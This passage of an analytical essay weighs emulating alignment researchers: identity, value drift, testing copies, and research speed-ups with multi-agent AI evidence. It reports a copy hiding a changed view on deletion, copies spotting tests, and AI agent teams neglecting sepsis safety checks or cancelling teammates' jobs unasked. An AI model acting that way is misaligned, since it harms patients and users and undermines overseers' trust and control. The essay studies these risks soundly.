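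All these probabilities are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of a moratorium that begins before AGI exists. In that case, emulation would take decades, and earlier funding would be more useful because there would be no AGI to redo the research. For example, if the money saved one year of a 20-year project, the same formula would give at most 1.8%, twice Binder's best case. But the moratorium would have to last around 20 years, plus the time the emulations need to do their research. At five times human speed, ten years of serial work would take two more years.

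In autumn 2026 the leaders of the biggest AI companies proposed much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Ninety days is a quarter of the year that Binder thinks emulation would take with AGI's help, and about an eightieth of a 20-year project.

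OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The plan sets no fixed delay, so a limit could in principle hold for years if nobody could show adequate safeguards. But companies would be trying to pass each limit as soon as they could, and the plan was still a proposal in early December.

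## Would a copy keep the person's abilities and values?

If somebody finished an emulation in time and could afford to run it, they would still have to find out whether it was the original person or somebody new with that person's memories. It might also be much worse at research than the original, or gradually stop caring about the things the original cared about.

Whether a copy keeps someone's abilities and values is a separate question from whether it is the same person. A researcher who develops severe amnesia is still the same person but can no longer do the job, while a copy could be a new person who does the job perfectly. Multiplying alignment researchers only requires copies to keep the abilities and values. If a copy thinks as well as the original did and works as honestly towards the same ends, its research is equally useful even if it is a different person. *Everything and More*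 (Mandelbaum, 2022) makes a similar point about using emulation to create AI, which could succeed even if it didn't preserve anyone's identity. But scanning destroys the brain, so a volunteer has good reason to care whether the copy would still be them.

### One original, two copies

Being exactly like someone is different from being that person. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but killing Chalmers and sparing the twin would still kill Chalmers.

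Some philosophers think that people are living organisms and survive only as long as the organism does. On this bodily continuity view, an emulation can't be the original person. The main rival view is psychological continuity, which holds that a future being is you if its beliefs, memories and preferences come from yours through a chain of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century accept some version of this view. They disagree about whether copying the contents of a brain is the right sort of cause.

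Copying is a problem for theories of identity based on psychological continuity because a person can be copied more than once. Suppose technicians destroy a researcher called Maria's brain by scanning it, then start two copies. Both inherit her mind in the same way. But if both are Maria, they must be the same person as each other, which is impossible because one can sleep while the other works.

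The usual solution is to add a rule that a person survives only if there is no branching. Oddly, Maria would then live on as one copy but not as two. Another is that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being most closely related to them. A few philosophers say instead that Maria was two people all along, who shared a body until the scan.

As *What Matters in Survival* explains, Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that we should value psychological continuity itself rather than identity, which normally accompanies it but doesn't have to. Starting a second copy takes nothing away from the first, so if waking up as one copy would have been good enough for Maria, waking up as two should be no worse, even if neither is strictly her.

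Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract thing, like a novel. There could then be many instances of one person, just as there can be many copies of one novel.

| View | Maria's brain destroyed, two copies running | Maria still alive as well |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Maria is dead and the copies are new people | Only the living original is Maria |
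| Psychological continuity without branching | Maria no longer exists, though she would have survived as a single copy | Maria no longer exists, though nobody harmed her body |
| Closest continuer | Neither copy is closer than the other, so probably neither is Maria | Only the living original is Maria |
| Several people all along | Maria was two people, and both survive | Maria was three people, and all survive |
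| Parfit | Neither copy is Maria, but both preserve what matters | The original and both copies preserve what matters |
| Minds as abstract things | Both copies are instances of Maria | All three are instances of Maria |

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive a destructive upload and one that they would. The first starts with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact. The biological Dave keeps his house and his friends, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and the digital copy isn't. If destroying his brain wouldn't change who the copy is, a destructive scan kills Dave. In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work. After 100 months he is entirely digital, yet he doesn't seem to have died in any of them. If the surgeons could do it in hours, and then in seconds, the process would become almost the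 same as a destructive upload, so Dave should survive that too.

At least one of these arguments must be wrong. Chalmers leans towards the view that the person would survive, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and considers gradual replacement the safest method. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it has no such advantage. The scans that davidad and Binder describe all slice or image a dead brain, so volunteers for them could not choose gradual replacement.

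Professional philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31% thought the person would die. Fewer would probably say that a person survives uploading, because some people who accept a duplicate made of flesh would not accept one made of software.

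### Who would agree to a scan?

A volunteer who hopes to wake up as the copy also needs it to be conscious. Chalmers thinks it would be, if it accurately reproduced how the brain works. He imagines replacing neurons one at a time while the person keeps behaving normally. Consciousness would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, fade without the person noticing, or stay, and he finds only the last plausible. Mandelbaum replies that some serious theories tie consciousness to the brain's biology, and that nobody has ruled them out.

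One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected mainly fanatics to volunteer. The commenter rejected the comparison with astronauts because astronauts expect to come home, while a scan means certain physical death and then an uncertain revival, probably with a damaged mind. Another commenter replied that 31 climbers died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top.

Some people would probably volunteer, but they would be unusual. Most would either be confident that the copy was them or care much less about their own survival than most people. Such people can be excellent researchers, but every copy would start with the same unusual outlook. Choosing candidates more carefully creates other biases. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wei Dai pointed out that selecting people for their skill at philosophy would produce too many atheists, and that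 much of the public might object.

Whether the copy is the same person as the original also affects the terms of its job. If it is a new person, it never agreed to those terms, and the original's signature doesn't obviously bind it.

### What a frozen copy could do

Davidad has compared the emulation that a scan would likely produce to H.M., an American patient who could not form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. H.M. could still hold a conversation, remember much of his early life and learn some skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised. A frozen emulation would be worse off than H.M., because none of its synapses could change in a lasting way.

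The organiser of the dialogue guessed that a frozen copy of his olympiad medallist would do about as well in the exam as the real one. A gold medallist had once described problem-solving to him, and it sounded like concentrating very hard until the answer appeared.

Steven Byrnes replied that the medallist had done much of the real work in the months beforehand. He agreed that people can do impressive things without changing their synapses. For example, someone asked to imagine an upside-down purple tree can answer questions about it at once, even if they have never thought about one before. He also allowed that the medallist might get a decent score. But he thought GPT-4 could already combine existing knowledge about as well as people do, and that neither it nor a frozen emulation could work out something new over days and weeks and then build on it.

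AI has since weakened part of this argument. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A system with fixed connections can evidently do deep research if it can write down its progress and reread it. But a language model can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, while a person can keep only a handful of things in mind.

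Binder expects a frozen emulation, one whose connections are fixed, to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. If it lasted ten minutes before its makers had to restart it, and spent half of that time reading notes at 250 words a minute, its notes on everything it had discovered since the scan would have to fit into 1,250 words. An olympiad paper lasts four and a half hours, so even a copy of the medallist might forget how a proof began. If minds with fixed connections can do good research, AI models are a far cheaper way to get them.

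The copy might not keep its old knowledge either. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But their median estimate was about a 40% chance that anyone could extract long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure.

Mandelbaum also worries about motivation. A wiring diagram leaves out dopamine, serotonin and hormones, which affect mood, drive and character. He argues that an upload without them might have no desire to do anything, in which case a billion such uploads would solve nothing. This is a good objection to copying only the wiring, but a weaker one to a plan that also measures receptors and models how these chemicals act. Mandelbaum adds that if consciousness needs biology, software might be unable to want anything. But an emulation that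 reproduced every relevant cause of the original's behaviour would still write papers, whether or not it felt any wish to.

### Would the copy care about the same things?

Cole Wyeth argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and that if it gained control of the world, it would protect that person and not let its successors harm them. He also makes a stronger claim, that an emulation could agree almost perfectly with its original and could even act purely on what the original wanted before the upload. He thinks the stronger claim is roughly true of some people but not others.

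Wyeth is confident of the weak claim but gives little evidence for it beyond his own feelings. He says he cares about future versions of himself whether they run on a brain or a computer, and that he would not exploit his own emulation. He concedes that an emulation might turn on its original if forced to work constantly for nothing, and that almost any emulation could be made to do so by torture. He also concedes that an emulation might go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it.

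A copy doing alignment research needs to care about more than its original, because someone can be devoted to one person and indifferent to everyone else. Wyeth expects his own copy to keep his other concerns, including his family and the survival of humanity. If so, the copy's values would be about as good as the original's, so it matters a great deal who is copied.

How long a copy would keep the person's values is a harder question. Wyeth himself expects a copy from a single upload to drift from its original, so that it would have to keep studying the original to remember accurately what that person wanted. He suspects the strong form of agreement would usually decay into the weak form, or something worse.

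One commenter pointed out that his values had changed over the past ten years. A copy running at five times human speed would live through ten years in two, so it would diverge from him sooner. Wyeth answered that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and that he still feels protective towards his younger self. The commenter thought people approve mostly because they judge the change by their current values, and he could imagine being horrified by the person he would be after several hundred years.

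The commenter's objection is sound, since a person who has changed will see almost any change in themselves as an improvement. But some changes are good. A researcher who never changed their mind about anything important would be no use to alignment research, so the aim can't be to keep a copy exactly as it was on the day of the scan.

### Small errors and big changes

Binder doubts that the copy would start out with the right character. Sedatives and lack of sleep can impair memory, and he points out that other small chemical changes affect how people feel and think. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still talk and reason.

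Binder therefore expects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning and emotion would be coherent but would resemble the original person under the long-term influence of a drug. He also thinks an error could push the emulation into a state no living brain can reach, and that the project might produce somebody who is drunk or insane.

The examples are less alarming than his conclusion. Millions of people take antidepressants and keep their jobs, friends and principles, and healthy people carry both versions of the COMT enzyme. This is only partly reassuring, because errors in the first emulation won't have been screened as these drugs and genetic differences have. Doctors prescribe antidepressants because trials have shown that most people tolerate them, and evolution has removed many of the genetic changes that would do serious damage.

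Binder also questions whether even a perfect copy would be easier to trust than an AI model, which developers will by then have tested and studied far more thoroughly. The copy would live in circumstances no human has ever faced. Its makers could record the state of every simulated synapse but would still have to work out what those states mean, as AI researchers must with a model's weights.

### Why values might drift

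Errors in the emulation itself are probably the most dangerous cause of drift, because they can accumulate. Suppose an error shifts the copy's values by a small amount, d, each day. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and after n days the typical total is

d × √n

If they always go in the same direction, the total is

d × n

Over ten years (3,650 days), random daily errors would add up to about 60 times one day's shift, while daily errors in the same direction would add up to 3,650 times. A wrong rule for how synapses change would probably produce errors in the same direction.

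Running faster than human speed would make an emulation's isolation worse. At five times human speed, an hour's meeting with ordinary people would feel like five hours, and a reply that takes a day would seem to take five. Fast copies might therefore talk mostly to each other. At one to three times human speed, which seems more realistic on present chips, they could still have something like a normal social life. Copies would also need a convincing virtual body and surroundings to stay sane.

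Copies may also change themselves deliberately. Some people who doubt that ordinary researchers could solve alignment want uploads because engineers could make them cleverer. Binder notes that this would change a mind far more than any antidepressant does. Competition would also create pressure to alter copies. One of Wyeth's commenters imagined a company whose altered minds could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and doubted that a company using only faithful copies could keep up. Wyeth hopes regulation could prevent this. He also suggests that emulations could safely write software tools for themselves, as long as they understood how the tools worked.

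Finally, a copy would learn that it is a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that builds a perfect duplicate of you while you are briefly unconscious. Both of you wake up in identical boxes with the same memories, and neither can tell who is the original. If the original is still alive, a copy that learns the truth finds that its home and marriage belong to somebody else. After a destructive scan, nobody else has a better claim to them, but the copy would know that the original died in the scan. Some people would cope well with this and others wouldn't, and it would be hard to predict who would.

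### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to restart from a saved copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, discussed groups of copies that would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values could diverge. In the passage quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a fresh copy of the same saved state would then replace each one.

The drawback of restarting from a fresh copy is that it loses everything the previous one learnt. Suppose a researcher needs three months to get up to speed on a project. A copy that restarts every year does nine months of useful work before each restart, one that restarts every four months does only one month, and one that restarts every three months does none. Frequent restarts would bring back most of the problems of a frozen emulation, even if the emulation could learn well.

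Its makers could instead test a later state, save it, and use it as the new starting point. The copies would then keep their knowledge, along with any drift the tests missed.

Restarting also depends on the copies continuing to agree to it. After several months, a copy has memories and perhaps friendships that its saved state lacks. It may not mind much being replaced by a very similar mind if it shares Parfit's view of personal identity. But if it has come to think of deletion as death, which is itself a kind of drift, it has a strong reason to hide its change of mind.

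Comparing copies loses less knowledge. The makers could start several from the same state, keep them apart, and ask them the same difficult questions every few months. Differences between their answers should reveal drift caused by different experiences or random errors. But if every copy learns by the same wrong rule, they may drift together and still agree, so the makers would also need to question a fresh copy to see how far the others had moved from the starting point. Each additional copy needs its own chips, which cost about $80 million for 2,000 hours on Binder's central estimate.

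Regular contact with the original would also help, since the original could argue with the copy and notice changes in its character. However, the original has to be alive. Chalmers wrote that no technology on the horizon could scan a brain in enough detail without destroying it, and that still seems true. Family and old colleagues could take the original's place, but they never had direct access to the original's thoughts, and waiting for them would slow the copy down.

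Copies would be less isolated if they ran at human speed and had ordinary company, but they would lose the extra serial time that made uploading attractive. Most of these remedies keep a copy closer to the original by limiting how much it can learn or how fast it can work.

### How to tell whether a copy is good enough

Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what makes a copy "good enough". A reasonable standard is that the copy should differ from the original person no more than that person differs from themselves at another time. In Park and colleagues' study, participants gave the same survey answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

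To apply this standard, testers would have to start before the scan. They could ask the researcher to review several dozen draft papers, choose between possible projects and explain the choices. The researcher would repeat these tasks with new material a few weeks later. After the scan, the copy would do a third round, and judges who didn't know which round was which would try to pick out the copy's. The material has to be new each time because a good copy would remember the researcher's earlier answers.

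A high-quality frozen emulation might pass this test if each task was short enough. The testers therefore also need to check whether the copy can learn, which is the ability Byrnes thinks matters most. They could give it a subject the original had never studied, let it work for several months, then set it problems it couldn't have solved at the start. The original would be dead, so the testers couldn't compare the two learning the same subject, but they could compare the copy's progress with how quickly the original had mastered other subjects.

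Animals would provide a better comparison. Researchers could scan twenty mice, teach the emulations a maze over several weeks, and teach the same maze to twenty living littermates. If the emulations learnt more slowly, forgot sooner or became unusually anxious, their rules for learning would probably be wrong. It would be reckless to scan a person before an experiment like this had worked.

Honesty and loyalty need another kind of test. Shulman suggested putting copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, while observing the emulation software directly. For example, testers could give a copy a chance to steal its own code or falsify a result, and see what it does. They could then repeat the test from the same saved state with small variations. If a copy behaves well in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behaviour is below about

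3 / n

So 300 clean trials would put the rate below 1%. If each trial took an hour, at $40,000 an hour, they would cost $12 million. The same number of hours with the AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment would cost $6,600. This supports Binder's claim that AI will be better tested than human copies, although testers may find a human copy's behaviour easier to interpret.

The formula applies only to situations like those in the trials. It does not cover a temptation that the testers didn't think of, or a copy that realises it is in a test. Short trials also cannot show how a copy will behave after years of work. Watching a copy through ten years of its own life would take three years and four months if it ran at three times human speed. Its makers could use it much sooner for work that other people can check completely, such as computer-verified proofs, where an error in the copy's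 character would do less harm.

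## How much more research would many copies produce?

A hundred copies of a researcher, each as able and honest as the original, would work a hundred times as many hours but almost certainly produce less than a hundred times as much research, because some steps have to wait for others and the copies would have many of the same ideas.

### Researchers who don't stack

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that solving alignment will take a lot of serial time because alignment researchers don't "stack". By this he means that a skilled team four times larger wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares thinks that anyone with the vision to lead alignment research pursues a new direction of their own. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano get no benefit from each other's research programmes, adding John Wentworth doesn't speed up either of them, and the mathematician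 Vanessa Kosoy is working on something different from all three. A leader who finds one or two like-minded people and good support staff might go about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting research leads to work in the same direction, and all failed.

He doesn't think the researchers are doing anything wrong. There are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that points towards a solution, and those who do seldom share the same one.

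Soares illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. A hundred leaders who started today would have a hundred solutions in 30 years and none before then.

One reader replaced the fixed 30 years with a random time. If a project has the same chance of succeeding every year and takes 30 years on average, the first of n independent projects will succeed after an average of 30/n years. Ten leaders would need three years, exactly as if they had stacked. But this model makes a project as likely to succeed in its first month as in its thirtieth year. It is more realistic to assume that every project needs some minimum time, m, followed by a random wait that averages w:

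average time to the first success = m + w/n

If m is 10 years and w is 20, one leader takes 30 years, ten take 12 and a hundred take 10.2. The first few extra leaders help a lot, but no number of them can finish in less than ten years. Soares accepts that approaches differ in length and that extra people therefore help somewhat. Kidd's case for funding more teams in parallel depends on the same point.

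Other readers thought Soares was describing habits that the field could change. Academics must build on earlier results to get published, but people who write about alignment on internet forums often get more credit for inventing their own framework. Good researchers are often poor managers, so a few failed attempts to organise them don't show that they can't be organised. Leaders who never collaborate can still save one another time, since a newcomer can read about a failed approach instead of spending years on it.

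### Would copies stack?

Copies would avoid the main obstacle Soares describes, because a hundred copies of Christiano would begin with the same intuition and could divide his research programme among them. Soares compares research leaders to Napoleon, who he thinks could easily have won his wars if he had been everywhere at once, but who never found other generals with his spark.

Napoleon had several battles to fight at the same time, so copies would have helped him. Copies don't help much with a 30-year research path if each step depends on the one before. A hundred copies on the same path are also only one attempt at the problem, because they all fail if the approach is wrong. In the formula above, n would still be 1, although the copies might finish the attempt faster.

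The copies could agree to try different approaches, since most good research leads have ideas they never find time for. But a lead's tenth-best idea is probably much worse than the best one, and Soares thinks most people make little progress without an intuition to guide them.

### Work that has to wait

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a project:

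speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that is serial and N is the number of workers. If 20% of a project is serial, a hundred copies finish it 1/(0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8 times as fast as one. A ten-year project would take about two years and one month, and the copies would have no work to do on it for about 95% of their combined time.

| Serial share | 10 copies | 100 copies | Unlimited copies |
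|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times as fast | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Nobody seems to have measured the serial share of alignment research. It is probably low for some experimental work, because a laboratory with enough chips can try a thousand training methods at once. It is likely higher for theory, since each new concept tends to depend on the last.

The law applies to a single project of fixed size. Idle copies could work on other projects, so a hundred copies could increase the field's total output by far more than a factor of 4.8. This is more useful if alignment consists of many separate problems than if the rest of the work depends on one result.

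Faster copies are different, because speed also shortens the serial thinking. Suppose the copies run at three times human speed, near the top of what seems realistic on present chips, and half of the serial work consists of waiting for experiments. The speed-up is then

1 / (0.1/3 + 0.1 + 0.8/300) ≈ 7.4

Tripling the copies' speed makes the project only about one and a half times as fast, because the experiments take as long as before.

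### Each extra researcher adds less

Even when work divides well, researchers duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the easiest discoveries. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and usually model it as

output = N^λ

where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies produce ten times as much as one, and doubling their number adds only 41%.

The economist Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates based on patents and research spending ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. Later studies of companies often found a figure near 0.5. Models of economy-wide growth, which Charles Jones helped develop in the 1990s, tend to assume a higher value, often 0.75 or 1.

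| λ | Output of 100 researchers, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times |
| 1 | 100 times |

This range is huge, and patents are a poor guide to alignment research. A company that doubles its research budget may have to hire less able people or pay higher wages, which lowers the measured λ, whereas the hundredth copy of a researcher would be as good as the first. But copies would tend to have the same ideas at the same time, so they would duplicate more work unless somebody divided it carefully. It isn't clear which effect is larger. These estimates also already include some of the delay from serial work, so applying the full penalty from Amdahl's law would count that part twice.

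How much the losses matter depends on how much work remains. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety so far, with a middle figure of about 10,000, and guesses that the field is 10% to 20% of the way to a solution. If the middle figure is right and later work is as productive as earlier work, the field would need another 40,000 to 90,000 person-years. A hundred copies at three times human speed would take 130 to 300 years to do that work, even with no duplication. The thousand copies at ten times human speed in the optimistic calculation would take four to nine years.

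The essay's totals come from rough calculations by AI models, which gave different results, and its 10% to 20% is one person's judgement. Its comparisons with other problems are more useful. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took more than three million. It estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Money can't easily buy progress on a problem like that, because few people are able to work on it and the answer may need an idea nobody has had.

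The essay's author expects alignment to be more like nuclear or aviation safety, where people add layers of precautions and keep fixing faults. Copies could divide that kind of work fairly easily. If alignment is more like P versus NP, copying would at least relieve the shortage of qualified people, but a hundred copies of someone who can't see the missing idea probably wouldn't see it either.

### A hundred reviewers with the same blind spot

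Researchers also judge one another's work, and here identical colleagues are least useful. Suppose N people each estimate how safe a plan is, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Averaging their answers reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

A hundred copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 100/50.5, or about two, independent copies. A million would still count as about two, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ from copy to copy.

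No one knows what r would be for copies of a person. It would probably be low for slips of attention, which a second copy could easily catch, but it would be much higher for a mistaken assumption the original had held for years. Mistaken assumptions are also more likely than slips to ruin a plan for aligning AI.

The formula applies to judgements that people average together, not to searches for something that anyone can check once it is found. If one of a hundred copies finds a proof, a computer can verify it, however similar the copies are. Copies would therefore be more useful for research with checkable answers than for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

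### What copying gains

Some advantages of copying partly make up for these losses. The field could copy its best researcher rather than hire its hundredth best. Suppose the best lead is three times as productive as an average one. If λ is 0.5 for copies, a hundred copies of that person produce as much as 30 average leads would without any duplication. If λ is 0.75 for a varied group, a hundred different average leads produce as much as 32. With these made-up but reasonable numbers, the two groups are about equal, and copying avoids the need to find a hundred research leads.

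The difficulty is knowing whom to copy. Experts disagree about conceptual work, so whoever chooses the original must already have a view about which of them is right. Hiring a hundred different people instead spreads the risk of choosing someone who is wrong.

Copying would also save training time. If a researcher needs three months to get up to speed on a project, the makers could train one copy and copy it 99 times, saving nearly 25 years of combined training time. They could do this again whenever one copy learned something the others needed, although each new batch would replace copies that had learned different things.

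Copies should also find it easier to work together. A team of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of a hundred contains 4,950. This is one reason adding people to a late software project can make it later. A team of copies would have just as many pairs, but their conversations should be shorter because they use words in the same way and know how far to trust each other. This advantage would fade as the copies had different experiences.

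### Copies of several people

The obvious compromise is to copy more than one researcher. Suppose the errors of two copies of the same person have a correlation of 0.5 and the errors of two different people have a correlation of 0.2, since people in one field also share assumptions. If N is the total number of copies and each original has m of them, the effective number of judges becomes

N / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.5 + (N − m) × 0.2)

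| Originals | Copies of each | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 |

Ten originals provide most of the benefit of a hundred different people. The correlations are only illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever copies of one person agree substantially more than different people do. Even two originals would be much better than one if they disagree strongly.

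A mixed group would need a separate scan of each original. It would also bring back some of the problem Soares describes, because copies of Yudkowsky and copies of Christiano would want to work on different things. Each original's copies should probably work on that person's own programme and review the other groups' results. But a mixed group would be less likely to act as a single political bloc.

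### Evidence from AI models

Nobody has run many copies of a person, but developers often run many instances of one AI model, which is only an analogy. The instances start out identical, as copies would, but unlike copied researchers, they have no memory of working with colleagues, and developers have trained them to stay within their instructions.

The closest example is Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the nine instances of Claude did better when each had a different suggested starting point. Very small differences can also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources to finish eight jobs. Giving each agent a different random number barely changed the total demand for each resource, but it made the choices within groups vary enough that nine of 24 groups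 finished every job.

Switching to a different AI model adds less variety than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

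On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the first result is 0.4. In the formula for judges, an r of 0.4 would make a hundred models equivalent to about two and a half independent ones, though this measure of agreement isn't quite the same as r. These were different models, so instances of the same model presumably agree even more. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found that one model's answers to a task vary less than the human examples it learned from, and that making its choices more random doesn't solve the problem.

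They also had models mark each other's answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. Copies who review each other's alignment research could make both mistakes, and the second would be especially harmful if one copy had found something the others had missed.

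### When everybody leaves it to somebody else

Groups of instances can also be less careful than a single instance. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

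The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for the next two models, and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

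Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is somebody else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less of it on the news task.

The most effective fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. This closed most of the gap on both tasks, though one model's teams still fell 8 points short on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

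All the models were versions of Claude, and the programmers in the basic team could not message each other, so the results may not apply to every kind of team. But psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in humans since the 1960s, and human copies would probably be prone to it too. A hundred copies of a careful researcher might each assume that another had checked the plan.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) found larger losses when agents shared resources. In 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, they compared a single agent that served everybody with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had agents that shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the most valuable work possible if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't.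 The single agent completed 64%.

As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models often cancelled or cut back teammates' jobs without asking.

Adding a lead improved results for teams of every size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. No remedy worked in every setting. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. When agents arranged group meals and trips, restricting the final booking to a lead made no difference, but requiring agents to read their messages first helped a lot.

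This analogy is weaker because each agent had its own user to please, whereas copies would mostly want the same thing. But copies working on different projects would still compete for chips to run experiments, and each might think its own project mattered most. Both studies suggest a large group of copies would need a clear division of work and someone in charge of the result.

### Would a hundred years be enough?

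The formulas assume that more work brings researchers closer to a solution. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* rejected that assumption, expecting a century of research by unenhanced people to end in a plausible wrong answer. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, explains this view by arguing that people's belief that they have solved alignment is only weak evidence that they have.

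*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website, gives the pessimists' view that alignment is probably solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers on the first critical try. This is why they want cleverer people rather than more of the same ones.

Other commenters on the uploading dialogue questioned the prediction. One asked whether it covered only a typical group of today's alignment researchers, or also the most careful tenth of them, or a group made up only of Yudkowsky copies. The same commenter asked whether the researchers had to build AGI when the hundred years ended. If they could decide they weren't ready and keep working, a wrong answer would be fatal only if they believed it. The optimist added that researchers with a hundred years could find ways to make themselves smarter, so anyone who trusts enhanced researchers should have some hope for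 unenhanced ones with enough time.

A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that unenhanced people might solve the technical problem within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach, and that many of them thought about the problem in similar ways. Such a small number of attempts is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. If the commenter is right, the field needs more variety, which a hundred copies of one of those people would not provide.

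The optimists are probably right that a century would be long enough to make progress, since the field is only about 25 years old and most of its researchers joined recently. But the pessimists also seem right to doubt that the researchers could tell when they had succeeded. Cryptographers faced a similar problem, because the designer of a code is a poor judge of whether it is secure, so rivals tried to break one another's codes. Alignment researchers can do the same with today's AI models, but they can't yet test a plan on a system much more capable than themselves.

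Copying could make overconfidence worse. If one person becomes convinced of a wrong answer, a hundred copies of that person may well agree, and their agreement would look like a consensus. At three times human speed, they would finish their century of research in about 33 years, and everyone else would have only that long to find the mistake.

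## Risks: faster AI, theft, concentrated power and mistreatment

Copying researchers could do harm in ways other than a shared mistake. The research needed to make copies might help other people build dangerous AI. Someone might steal a copy, whoever controls the copies might gain too much power, and the copies might suffer.

### Partial emulations would come first

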